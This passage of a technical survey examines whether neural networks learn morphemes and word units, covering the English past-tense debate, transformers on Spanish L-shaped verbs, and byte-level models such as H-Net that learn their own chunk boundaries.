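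These models read subword tokens, so a token boundary may already separate part of the ending from the stem, although Mo and colleagues found no significant relation between the affix score and how the tokens divided the name. Drug endings are also unusually informative, because the World Health Organization assigns many of them to particular classes of drug. Nobody assigns surname endings such as "-ov" or "-berger", so a character-level network would have to learn where they begin from less regular examples.

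## Inflecting invented and irregular verbs

Swapping stems and endings in drug names is a variant of a much older test. In 1958 Jean Berko asked children to inflect words she had invented. A child may have memorised "witches" but cannot have memorised "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch", so Berko took such answers as evidence of an unconscious rule. The same test works for verbs, since nobody has memorised "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick".

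A network that inflects an invented verb correctly may be using a rule or an analogy, as with suffixes on invented stems. It could produce "ricked" by applying a rule that adds "-ed", or because "rick" resembles "kick", "lick" and "pick".

### A network without rules

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) set out to show that a network could behave as if it followed the past-tense rule without containing that rule. They also wanted to reproduce how children learn. Children first use a few common forms correctly, such as "came" and "went", then start to say "comed" or "camed", and later return to the correct forms.

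Their network was not a character-level model, because it received all the sounds of a verb at once, as a set of overlapping triples. Each of its 460 input units stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, and another 460 units described the past tense in the same way. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights. Output unit i switched on with probability

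p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ − θᵢ) / T)),

where aⱼ is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two units, θᵢ is a threshold and T controls how random the response is. If a unit was off when the correct past tense required it to be on, training slightly raised the weights from the active inputs. In the opposite case, it lowered them.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. When the new verbs were added, the network got worse at the common irregular ones. For about 20 passes through the data, regularised forms such as "comed" were stronger than the correct ones, and then the network recovered.

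They tested the network on 86 verbs it had not seen. For 48 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was the only strong response, and for another 12 it competed with a wrong one. Its responses also included "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "squawked" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, argued that the network failed both at its task and as a theory of how children learn. They noted that none of its units or connections corresponds to a word, a morpheme or a rule. In their own account, people form regular past tenses with a rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory, occasionally extending an irregular pattern by analogy.

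Some of their objections concerned the triples. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain exactly the same triples, so the network could not distinguish them. They also objected that the childlike dip in performance came from the training schedule. The share of irregular verbs dropped from 80 percent to 20 percent when the 410 verbs were added, whereas the share that children hear stays constant.

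Pinker and Prince estimated that the network ranked the correct past tense first for only about 67 percent of verbs. This matches its score on unseen regular verbs, 48 out of 72 correct, so the estimate probably describes generalisation to new verbs. On the 420 training verbs, the network made almost no errors by the end of training.

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, wrote that it was not clear who had won the debate.

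### Reading and writing one sound at a time

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, argued that newer networks had overcome most of these objections. They used an encoder-decoder made of two LSTMs. The encoder reads the present tense one sound at a time, and the decoder writes the past tense one sound at a time, using attention over the encoder's hidden states. Because the input preserves the order of the sounds, *algal* and *algalgal* no longer have the same representation.

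They took 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and used 80 percent for training. For comparison, they trained Albright and Hayes's (2003) rule learner, which compares present and past forms, extracts many rules of varying generality and gives each a confidence score. The table shows the percentage of past tenses each system got right.

| System | Regular, in training | Irregular, in training | Regular, new | Irregular, new |
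|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 99.9 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 28.6 |
| Rule learner | 99.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The low score on irregular verbs missing from the training data is not a failure, since nobody can know that "throw" becomes "threw" without having heard it. The network's errors on these verbs were all regularized forms like "throwed". Most of the verbs it got right, such as "retell", were prefixed versions of verbs in the training data.

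Kirov and Cotterell then compared the network with people. Albright and Hayes had asked 24 people for the past tenses of several dozen invented verbs, such as "rife", and counted how many gave a regular form ("rifed") or a particular irregular one ("rofe"). Kirov and Cotterell calculated the rank correlation between these counts and the network's probabilities. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The network's correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner.

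### Twenty copies of the network

Those correlations came from a single trained network. In *Are we there yet?* (2019), Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater trained 20 copies from different random starting points. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's results were near the top of both ranges or above them.

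The measure itself could cause some of this variation. The networks usually gave more than 98 percent of the probability to one form. For example, one network gave "nolded" 98.7 percent as the past tense of "nold". The ranking across verbs therefore depended on very small differences. Corkery and colleagues also counted how often a network's five most probable answers included every past tense that Albright and Hayes had considered plausible. That share also varied, from 29 to 47 percent.

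They then treated each copy as one participant in an experiment, training 50 networks and pooling 100 sampled answers per verb from each. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but 0.19 for irregular ones. People preferred an irregular form to the regular one for only one verb, using "chind" as its own past tense. The networks' most common answer was irregular for four verbs, and for "chind" it was "chound". Corkery and colleagues compared the systems on eight measures of fit to human answers and ratings, and the older rule learner did best on six.

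### Known verbs, new verbs and human answers

These experiments measure whether a network inflects known verbs correctly, inflects new verbs correctly, and responds to new verbs as people do. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Corkery and colleagues' networks fitted the human answers better after 10 passes through the training data (0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones) than after 100, but after 10 passes they got only 6.5 percent of the real irregular verbs right.

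Correct inflections of known verbs are not evidence that a network has learned morphemes as units, because it could have memorized each form. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models come to prefer correct inflections by a factor of about 30 early in training, but it tested only real words, so memorization could also explain this result.

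Inflecting new verbs is more relevant, since the network has to combine a stem and an ending that have never occurred together. But Albright and Hayes chose invented verbs that sound like ordinary English, so analogy with real verbs could explain the results. Corkery and colleagues suggest a stricter test with verbs such as "to out-Gorbachev", which few English verbs resemble. If the network gave such a verb a regular past tense, that would be better evidence that it treats the ending as independent of particular stems.

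How closely a network's answers resemble people's has little bearing on whether it has morpheme units. The rule learner contains explicit rules for adding the past-tense ending, yet its answers correlated only modestly with people's. If people do not use morphemes, a network could also imitate them closely without using any. Pinker and Prince drew a similar distinction in a letter about their paper. They wrote that their concern was how people learn the past-tense rule, and that they had never claimed such networks cannot learn it in principle.

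Corkery and colleagues also examined the internal states of one of their networks. The encoder's final states grouped verbs by their last sounds, with "strip", "grip" and "trip" close together. In the decoder, the states for individual sounds fell into three groups that match the three pronunciations of the regular ending: "t" in "sacked", "d" in "sagged" and "id" in "patted". The network had therefore learned which sounds require which pronunciation of the ending, but this does not show that it treats the three as one past-tense suffix.

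### The Spanish "L"

English past tenses fit a theory of morphemes well because the regular ending has a clear function, but some Spanish verbs fit it less well. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, studied verbs such as *poner* ("to put"), which has two stems in the present tense. The present tense has an indicative, the ordinary form for statements, and a subjunctive, which follows expressions such as "it is necessary that".

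| Person | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you (singular) | pones | **pong**as |
| he, she | pone | **pong**a |
| we | ponemos | **pong**amos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | **pong**áis |
| they | ponen | **pong**an |

The stem *pong-* occurs throughout the subjunctive and in a single indicative form, a distribution that linguists call L-shaped. About 7 percent of Spanish verbs have it. "I put" and the subjunctive forms share no meaning that "you put" lacks, and the sounds do not explain the pattern either. The "g" is hard to describe as a morpheme because it has no consistent function.

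Such patterns support a view that Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues trace to Matthews (1972) and to Ackerman, Blevins and Malouf (2009). On this view, speakers store whole inflected words, rather than building them from stored morphemes, and know how to predict one form of a verb from another. A Spanish speaker who hears *ponga* for the first time can infer *pongo* and *pongas* because the corresponding forms of other verbs also share a stem.

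A defender of morphemes can still explain the L-shaped pattern by saying that speakers store two versions of one stem, *pon-* and *pong-*, along with a list of which verb forms use each. The endings also look like morphemes, since *pongo* has the same "-o" as the regular *como* ("I eat").

### Five networks and three mixtures of verbs

The networks in the 2026 study were character-level encoder-decoder transformers that read and wrote Spanish in phonetic symbols. Each received two forms of a verb, with grammatical tags, and had to produce a third. For example, given *pongo* (first person singular, indicative) and *ponga* (first person singular, subjunctive), it had to produce the second person singular of the subjunctive, *pongas*. Because the researchers supplied the grammatical categories, success would not show that a network can discover them from text.

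A transformer needs information about the order of its input, which it normally gets from a position code for each symbol. Two of the five designs gave tags their own positions, like letters. The other three gave every tag the same fixed position, because a tag's meaning doesn't depend on where it appears. One design encoded each tag as seven numbers, two for mood, three for person and two for singular or plural, so the tag for *pongo* was 1,0 | 1,0,0 | 1,0. Another used four yes-or-no features: whether the subject takes part in the conversation, whether it is the speaker, whether it is plural and whether the mood is indicative.

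The researchers trained 12 networks of each design on 232 verbs, of which 10, 50 or 90 percent were L-shaped, and tested them on verbs outside the training data. The table gives the percentage correct for the mixture with 10 percent L-shaped verbs, which is closest to real Spanish.

| Position of tags | Encoding of tags | L-shaped verbs, whole form | L-shaped verbs, stem only | Regular verbs, whole form |
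|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | one symbol | 37 | 57 | 62 |
| In sequence | one symbol per feature | 10 | 40 | 58 |
| Fixed | one symbol | 58 | 71 | 72 |
| Fixed | seven numbers | 55 | 68 | 68 |
| Fixed | four features | 56 | 75 | 67 |

Fixed positions clearly helped, and how the tag was encoded made little difference among the networks with fixed positions. The frequency of a verb type mattered even more. When 90 percent of the verbs were L-shaped, all five designs got 88 to 90 percent of the L-shaped forms right but only 24 to 29 percent of the regular ones. A network that kept the stem unchanged by default should not have done so badly on regular verbs just because they were rare.

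Their earlier study, *Frequency matters* (2024), found a similar dependence on particular consonants. With the 10 percent mixture, the networks got 77.4 percent of forms right for verbs that alternate like *poner*, but 26.2 percent for the rarer alternation in *decir* ("to say"), as in *dice* and *diga*. When an alternation was rare or absent in training, the networks tended to leave the stem unchanged. The study also notes that some test verbs differ from a training verb only in a prefix, which may have inflated the scores.

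The 2026 study also reports that the networks with fixed tag positions recovered the L-shape itself, but its analysis can find an "L" even when a network has learned nothing about the pattern. For each of the 12 forms, the researchers took the stem accuracy over all test verbs. They kept it unchanged for the seven forms in the "L", replaced it with 1 minus the accuracy for the other five, and checked whether a clustering algorithm separated the two groups. If a tenth of the verbs are L-shaped, a network that always uses the regular stem has an accuracy of 0.9 on the seven forms and 1.0 on the other five, so the scores become 0.9 and 0, a perfect "L". The accuracies in the table are better evidence that these networks learned something about the pattern.

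### "Llutes" and "lluso"

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues compared their networks with 107 Spanish speakers from an experiment by Nevins, Rodrigues and Tang (2015). Some participants read sentences with two forms of an invented verb, such as *tú llutes* ("you llute") and *yo lluso* ("I llute"), and filled in a third form after "it is necessary that you". The L-shaped pattern predicts *llusas*, with the stem of the "I" form, rather than *llutas*. Other participants saw the "you" forms of both moods and supplied the "I" form. The table gives the percentage of answers with the predicted stem, for networks trained on the 10 percent mixture.

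| Who answered | "I" form, indicative | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37 | 27–29 |
| Networks with tags in sequence | 47–50 | 47–50 |
| Networks with fixed tag positions | 0–4 | 79–88 |

Averaged over all the forms, every design scored above the human mean of 33 percent, which the study describes as outperforming people. The human mean is low because most people preferred the stem that didn't count toward the score. Both stems are visible in the question, so choosing one at random would give about 50 percent, and the networks with tags in sequence did no better than that.

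The networks with fixed tag positions used the stem of the "I" form *lluso* to form the subjunctive, but when they saw *llutes* and *llusas*, they almost never produced *lluso*. They had learned the relation between these forms in only one direction. On the whole-form view, a speaker who knows the L-shaped pattern should be able to use it in both directions. People did not show the same asymmetry, and were slightly more willing to use the L-shaped stem in the "I" form.

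Spanish speakers may still have learned the pattern. The invented verbs alternate between consonants such as "s" and "t", which no real Spanish verb of this type does, so people may have had nothing to compare them with. The same problem affects the networks. When Cappellaro and colleagues (2024) had Italian speakers choose between two ready-made forms, about 60 percent preferred the L-shaped one. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), the same team found that networks trained on the 10 percent mixture used the L-shaped stem more often when an invented verb resembled a real L-shaped one. Resemblance had no significant effect on people's answers, but there were only 749 of these, compared with about 8,000 from the networks.

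That study also contains some evidence about endings, which bears more directly on morphemes. With the 10 percent mixture, the networks produced the predicted stem for 49.4 percent of the invented verbs but the whole predicted form for only 20.8 percent, so when the stem was right, the rest of the word was right 42 percent of the time. The corresponding figure in *Frequency matters* for real L-shaped verbs outside the training data is 65 percent (36.75 out of 56.7). The comparison is rough because the two studies identified stems slightly differently. But if the network could attach "-as" as a unit to any stem, an unfamiliar stem should not have made the ending so much harder.

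Invented verbs with a real alternation, such as *fones* and *fongo*, would show whether the unfamiliar consonants caused the failures. They would not show whether a network uses morphemes or relations among whole forms, because it could produce *fongas* either by joining a stem to "-as" or by copying *fongo* and changing its end. Answering that question requires intervening inside the network. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* did this for the choice between "a" and "an", using invented tokens whose input representations differed only along one direction. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues left the study of their networks' internal representations to future work.

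## Byte-level transformers that form their own chunks of text

Hahn and Baroni found word boundaries by searching their networks' hidden units, but it remained unknown whether the networks used these boundaries. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, July 2025) describes H-Net, a byte-level model designed to replace subword tokens. H-Net uses boundaries to cut its input into chunks, and most of its layers process only one hidden state per chunk. It learns where to cut while it learns to predict the next byte.

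The chunks are meant to reduce computation. An English letter takes one byte, a Persian letter two and a Chinese character three, and an English text has over four times as many bytes as subword tokens. Running every layer of a large transformer on every byte therefore takes a lot of computation.

### How H-Net cuts a text

H-Net has three parts. A small encoder computes a hidden state for every byte. A large transformer, the main network, receives one state per chunk. A small decoder combines the main network's output with the encoder's states and predicts the next byte. The encoder and decoder consist of recurrent layers, so only the main network is a transformer.

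To find the cuts, H-Net compares each byte's state with the one before it. If xₜ is the encoder's state at byte t, the boundary score is

pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(W₁xₜ, W₂xₜ₋₁)),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. H-Net cuts wherever the score is at least 0.5, so neighbouring states have to be quite dissimilar. The cosines in this example are invented.

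| Byte | Cosine with the previous state | Score | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | – | 1.00 | yes (first byte) |
| h | 0.8 | 0.10 | no |
| e | 0.6 | 0.20 | no |
| space | −0.6 | 0.80 | yes |
| c | 0.4 | 0.30 | no |
| a | 0.8 | 0.10 | no |
| t | 0.9 | 0.05 | no |
| space | −0.7 | 0.85 | yes |

The main network receives only the states at the three cuts. The encoder reads from left to right, so its state at the second space can already summarise "cat". Hwang and colleagues also tried averaging all the states in a chunk, which worked about equally well. The decoder still gets the encoder's state for every byte, so the spelling is not lost.

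A cut is a yes-or-no decision, which makes it hard to train, because a slight change in the weights usually changes no cut at all. H-Net therefore blends the main network's output for each chunk, zⱼ, with the blended output for the chunk before:

z̄ⱼ = pⱼzⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)z̄ⱼ₋₁.

At a score of 0.8, a fifth of the result comes from earlier chunks. This blending makes the prediction depend smoothly on the score, so training can raise or lower the score. When Hwang and colleagues left out the blending, the number of cuts fluctuated wildly during training and predictions got worse.

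Something also has to limit the number of cuts. A network that cut at every byte would save no computation, and one that hardly ever cut would lose information. A second term in the training loss sets the average:

L = N / (N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)],

where N is the target length of a chunk in bytes, F is the share of bytes with a cut and G is the average score. For a target of 6 bytes, L is 1 if F and G are both 1/6, and 1.8 if they are both 1/2. Near the target, L is almost flat. At one cut per 4.8 bytes it is about 1.013, and Hwang and colleagues multiplied the term by only 0.03 before adding it to the prediction error. Small departures from the target therefore cost the network next to nothing, and with a target of 6 bytes it ended up at 4.7 to 4.8.

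### Spaces, phrases and missing spaces

In the example text that Hwang and colleagues show, a one-stage H-Net cuts mostly at spaces. It learned to do this, since nothing in its design distinguishes a space from any other byte. But the target chunk length made this more likely, because cutting the training text at spaces and similar characters gives chunks that average 6.0 bytes, exactly the target.

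The average length also shows that H-Net does not cut only at spaces. Its chunks average 4.8 bytes, so it makes about 21 cuts per 100 bytes, and only about 17 of those could be at spaces or similar characters. At least a fifth of the cuts must be elsewhere, and Hwang and colleagues do not report how many of those are at morpheme boundaries.

The table compares the learned cuts with simpler rules for dividing text. All the models in it were trained on the same text and used about the same amount of computation per byte.

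| Where the cuts fall | Average length in bytes | Error in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Every six bytes | 6.0 | 0.780 |
| At spaces and similar characters | 6.0 | 0.755 |
| Learned, one stage | 4.8 | 0.755 |
| Learned, two stages | 7.0 | 0.743 |
| Subword tokens | 4.6 | 0.756 |

Cutting at spaces was clearly better than cutting every six bytes, so chunks that follow words help prediction. But the one-stage H-Net did no better than cutting at spaces, and a larger version did slightly worse (0.728 against 0.726). For English, learning where to cut mainly gave the benefit that spaces already provide.

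In a two-stage H-Net, the main network is itself an H-Net and cuts the sequence of chunks again. The first stage cut at spaces and after the first letters of words. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the rest of a word is easy to predict from its beginning. The second stage formed larger units, including single words and groups like "the backbone" and "such as". These units averaged 7.0 bytes, so at least one space in seven had no cut.

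"Such as" is a fixed expression, like the German *bis zu*, which Hahn and Baroni's boundary unit failed to separate, but "the backbone" is just an article and a noun. A few examples are not enough to tell whether the second stage groups words by meaning, by frequency or by how little information "the" adds.

Hwang and colleagues also deleted some of the spaces from an example text and ran the one-stage network on it again. It often still cut between the words, which it could not have done by detecting spaces alone. This is only one example, and they give no count of correct and missed boundaries. The network had also been trained on text with spaces, which mark where words end, whereas Hahn and Baroni's networks were trained on text without them.

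Chinese is a better test of learning without spaces because it is written without them. A two-stage H-Net trained on Chinese had an error of 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.740 for a model with subword tokens and 0.748 for one that cut at spaces and similar characters. The H-Net's chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, or just under two Chinese characters, and two characters is a common length for a Chinese word. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the chunks with a list of words or a segmented text, so the similarity in length may be a coincidence.

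### Does the position of a cut mean anything?

In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) point out that Hwang and colleagues judged the cuts mainly by inspecting examples, and propose a measure called boundary enrichment. It is the average prediction error at the starts of chunks divided by the average error over all bytes. If the error is 2.0 bits at the starts of chunks and 0.8 bits overall, the enrichment is 2.5.

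They also shifted the whole pattern of cuts along the text, which keeps the spacing of the cuts but destroys their relation to the words. The real cuts fell on bytes that were significantly harder to predict than those at the shifted cuts. This is a good control for chance, but it tests difficulty, not morphology. A byte can be hard to predict because a new word starts there or because a name has an unusual spelling.

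Neitemeier and colleagues also doubt the explanation for H-Net's boundary score. Hwang and colleagues chose dissimilarity because they expected neighbouring states to differ most where the context changes, and they found that a simpler score computed from one state at a time worked worse. Neitemeier and colleagues suggest that dissimilarity works better because of its starting values. In an untrained network the cosines are all close to 0 and the scores close to 0.5, so training takes a while to push the scores far in either direction. This delay may keep the network from settling on too few cuts before it has learned anything useful.

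In a small artificial task, the simpler score at first produced too few cuts. When Neitemeier and colleagues changed the blending to work byte by byte instead of chunk by chunk, the problem disappeared and the simpler score outperformed the cosine score. The dissimilarity score's success is therefore weak evidence that states change most at linguistic boundaries.

The cuts can also differ between networks that predict almost equally well, so whole-word chunks evidently aren't necessary for good prediction. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, trained two one-stage H-Nets of 1.3 billion weights. The one with the usual fixed target chunk length cut "checking" after "ch", put "ecking" and the following "the" in one chunk, and cut "model" into three. The other, whose target length rose during training, kept both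 words whole. Their chunks averaged 4.35 and 4.37 bytes, and their errors were 0.766 and 0.760 bits per byte, respectively. Kádár and colleagues had similarly found in 2018 that changing the boundary detectors altered the segmentation but not the quality of prediction.

### Persian morphemes

In *H-NET++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) trained an extended version of H-Net on about 1.4 billion tokens of Persian. They compared the model's chunk boundaries with morpheme boundaries marked by hand in 2,000 sentences. For example, the model divided *ketab-hayam* ("my books") into *ketab* ("book"), the plural marker *hay* and *am* ("my").

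| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Net++ | 76.3 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| H-Net without the extensions | 71.2 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| ByT5 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 52.3 |
| MegaByte, fixed chunks | 35.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |

The abstract says that the chunks match Persian morphology "without explicit supervision". But H-Net++ was trained with a loss term that rewards cuts at the morpheme boundaries found by a rule-based analyser, so its F1 score of 73.8 is not evidence that a network can discover morphemes from text alone. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also trained a version without this term, and prediction error rose from 1.183 to 1.201 bits per byte. They don't report that version's F1 score, which would have shown how much the network learned without the analyser.

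The 68.4 of the base model is more relevant, since that model presumably had no such term. But Persian spelling already marks many of the boundaries. An invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, keeps two letters from joining and often stands between morphemes, as in *mi-ravam* ("I go"). In the training text, 97 percent of its occurrences were in compounds, in verb constructions or next to plural markers and other affixes. A program that cut at every space and every non-joiner might do quite well on the test, especially as the annotation focused on compounds and clitics. The paper has no such baseline, and it does not specify whether boundaries between words count towards the score.

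H-Net++ was trained only on Persian, yet it scored 45.3 on Tajik, a close relative written in Cyrillic, and 38.9 on Turkish. It is very unlikely to have learned how Tajik morphemes look in Cyrillic, so much of those scores probably comes from spaces, punctuation and a suitable chunk length, clues that were also available in Persian.

H-Net++ had another advantage over the original design. Its encoder reads the text in both directions, so it can use a word's ending to determine whether to place a boundary before it. By contrast, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's probe had to find the boundary in "drinking" before the network had read "ing".

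Some of the reported figures are also hard to believe. The MegaByte baseline supposedly cut once every 256 bytes. Its precision of 35.4 and recall of 27.8 would then imply 35.4 / 27.8 = 1.27 true boundaries per cut, or one every 201 bytes. That is about a hundred Persian letters, much longer than a word. Either the baseline did not work as described or the scores are wrong. The examples are also inconsistent, since *daneshgah* ("university") is a single chunk in one, where this is described as correct, but is divided into *danesh* and *gah* in another.

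Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, got a less favourable result for English without morphological supervision. Meyer's networks read characters and consider every way of dividing a word into units. "Dogs" has eight divisions, from the whole word to four single letters, and the probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all eight. Training favours the divisions that predict best. The networks changed their units rapidly at first, then settled on short ones that aligned only to a limited extent with morpheme boundaries.

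These units were still useful. On BLiMP, the grammar test mentioned earlier, Meyer's version of GPT-2 scored 78.2 percent after training on 100 million words, compared with 74.7 percent for GPT-2 with ordinary subword tokens. Meyer gave the networks the word boundaries, so the experiment tested only how they divided words into smaller parts. A 2022 version had found morphemes well in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which build words from long chains of affixes. Morphemes may be less useful as units in English because its words are short.

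### Copying "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily"

H-Net's design forces it to form chunks. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for chunks in a "flat" network, in which every layer processes a state for every byte. The network had 28 layers and about one billion weights. Three quarters of the layers kept a running memory, as a recurrent network does, and the rest used ordinary attention.

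In the first experiment, a copying test, Wang and colleagues wrote ten six-word phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", and removed the spaces. Each prompt contained an instruction to copy a phrase, followed by the phrase a second time. As the network predicted each letter of the second copy, they measured how it distributed its attention over the first copy. They averaged the results over the ten phrases.

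In the middle layers, the network's attention gathered at a few positions near the ends of the words in the first copy, and stayed there while the network predicted several letters in a row. If the network copied one letter at a time, its attention would move steadily through the first copy. Attention near the ends of words makes sense because the network processes text from left to right. At the "s" of "birds", it has processed the whole word, so the state there can hold all the letters needed for the copy.

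The test is small, and its design allows another explanation. All the words had five letters so that their ends would line up when Wang and colleagues averaged the phrases. A pattern that repeats every five bytes would therefore look the same as one that follows words. Testing random strings of letters would have revealed such a pattern, but the paper reports no such test.

The network's input also gave it some help in forming units. For each byte, the input included learned lists of numbers for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. At the "s" of "birds", the five-byte list stands for "birds", but at the "r" it stands for "etbir", a string that was rare in the training text. Different strings sometimes share a list, which makes the lists less informative, but the last letter of a common five-letter word would still have an unusually helpful input. Testing a network without these lists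 on words of mixed lengths would better show whether it forms word units by itself.

### Seven layers that work on averages

Attention shows which positions the network drew on, but not whether the states at those positions are enough for its later computations. In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues made some of the layers work on short spans of text instead of single bytes, without retraining the network.

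To choose the spans, they ran a smaller byte-level model over the prompt and started a new span at every byte whose prediction error was above a threshold. In "the quiet birds", the smaller model might predict "q" and "b" poorly, which would give the spans "the ", "quiet " and "birds". They set the threshold so that spans averaged about four bytes.

When the network reached the first of the selected layers, they replaced the states hᵢ in each span by their average,

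zⱼ = average of hᵢ over the bytes i in span j.

The selected layers then processed this shorter sequence. Afterwards, each byte got its old state back, plus the change Δⱼ that the layers had made to the average of the latest completed span:

ĥᵢ = hᵢ + Δⱼ.

When layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, worked this way, the model's performance stayed close to normal on tests of knowledge, letter manipulation and questions about images. Performance fell much more when early layers worked this way. A comparable model with subword tokens got substantially worse with almost any choice of layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that byte-level transformers form their own local units, which later layers can use in place of single bytes.

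The result makes it unlikely that layers 21 to 27 need a separate state for every byte of the prompt. It is weaker evidence that they use the particular units Wang and colleagues gave them, because the bytes kept their old states and the seven layers could only add to them. If these layers contribute little to processing a prompt, almost any treatment would leave performance intact. The paper doesn't report three controls that would settle this: skipping the seven layers for the prompt, cutting the prompt into equal spans of four bytes, and cutting it at random. The intervention also didn't group bytes in the answer, since every byte that the network generated formed its own span.

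The comparison with the subword model was uneven as well. Its spans averaged four tokens, and a token averaged 4.56 bytes, so a typical span covered about 18 bytes, or three English words. Averaging three words loses far more information than averaging most of one word, as the byte-level model's spans did. The byte-level model had also been trained on similar input, since it received averages of four neighbouring bytes for the first 30 percent of its training updates. The subword model had no such phase. The comparison would have been fairer with spans of 18 bytes for the byte-level model, or of a single token for the subword model.

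Most important for the question of morphemes, the spans came from another network's prediction errors, not from a dictionary or a morphological analysis. Errors tend to be high where words begin, but spans of four bytes are too short to be whole words. If English words with their spaces average six bytes, as in H-Net's training text, at least a third of the spans must begin somewhere other than the start of a word. Nobody has checked how many of those begin where a morpheme begins.

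The pattern of errors is also similar with and without built-in chunks. In the flat network, 56.6 percent of bytes had an error below 0.1 bits and 7.4 percent had one above 4 bits, compared with 56.2 and 7.5 percent in the two-stage H-Net. This suggests that the text mostly determines which stretches are hard or easy, and that any good byte-level model will reflect this. If so, spans based on errors are reasonable pieces of text, but not necessarily the ones that this particular network formed.

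A direct test would vary the position of the cuts and keep their number the same. The experimenter could cut words at morpheme boundaries in one condition, such as "agree" and "ment", and elsewhere in the other, such as "agr" and "eement". If the network did better with cuts at morpheme boundaries, its middle or late layers would be sensitive to morphemes. If it did equally well in both conditions, short local averages of any sort would be enough.

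### What layers that see only words lose

Forcing a network to work on whole words has a drawback. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained English byte-level transformers in which some layers updated only one position per word. Spaces marked the word boundaries, so the networks did not learn where to divide the text. The main test was CUTE, which has tasks such as adding an "l" after every "t" in "little". All the networks first trained on a billion words of ordinary text. The table shows their scores after further training on CUTE examples alone, or on a mixture containing only 1 percent CUTE examples.

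| 12-layer network | CUTE examples alone | Mixture | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 94.0 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| 6 middle layers on words | 37.8 | 15.1 | 38.9 |
| 8 middle layers on words | 27.1 | 14.0 | 40.5 |
| 10 middle layers on words | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.8 |
| 10 middle layers on words, but with attention to all bytes | 64.0 | 23.9 | 39.7 |
| Subword tokens | 35.5 | 23.1 | 42.4 |

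The network with ten word-level layers could not manipulate letters at all, although it did almost as well as the others on general tests. Information about the letters was still present, because the states at the other positions passed through these layers unchanged, but the layers could not attend to them. When Edman and Fraser let those ten layers attend to every byte again, the score rose from 0 to 64.0. One state per word was evidently enough for ordinary language tasks but did not make the spelling usable.

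Compression hurt larger networks less. When the networks had 24 layers and four times as much text, one with 18 word-level layers in the middle scored 91.6 after training on CUTE examples alone, against 97.5 for the purely byte-level one. On the mixture, the gap was still wide, at 26.4 against 55.8. So a bigger network can learn to work with letters despite the compression, but it needs more training on such tasks.

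Edman and Fraser did not test H-Net or any other network that learns where to divide text. Their results do not necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose network could still manipulate letters when seven of its 28 layers worked on averages. That network had learned with full access to every byte, its other 21 layers processed individual bytes, and it wrote its answers byte by byte. It could have finished most of its work on the letters before layer 21.

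## Subword-trained language models given single characters

Most large language models are trained on subword tokens, but researchers can give them single characters instead, because the vocabulary usually includes a token for each letter. For example, "cat" is normally one token, but it can also be entered as "c", "a" and "t". These experiments can show how a network assembles characters into units it has already learned, but not whether a network could learn those units from characters alone, because the model's vocabulary listed them throughout training.

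Language models trained on subwords handle text split into single characters surprisingly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models this way on 20 tests. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8 percent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 79.4 percent and OLMo-2-7B 62.0 percent. The models had probably learned a good deal about spelling from ordinary tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, treats "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so a model can relate the two words by their form only if it knows how the tokens are spelled.

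A subword-trained model given a question as single characters could work with letters throughout, or it could first rebuild the tokens it was trained on. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that models rebuild the tokens, a process they call word recovery.

### Comparing hidden states with token embeddings

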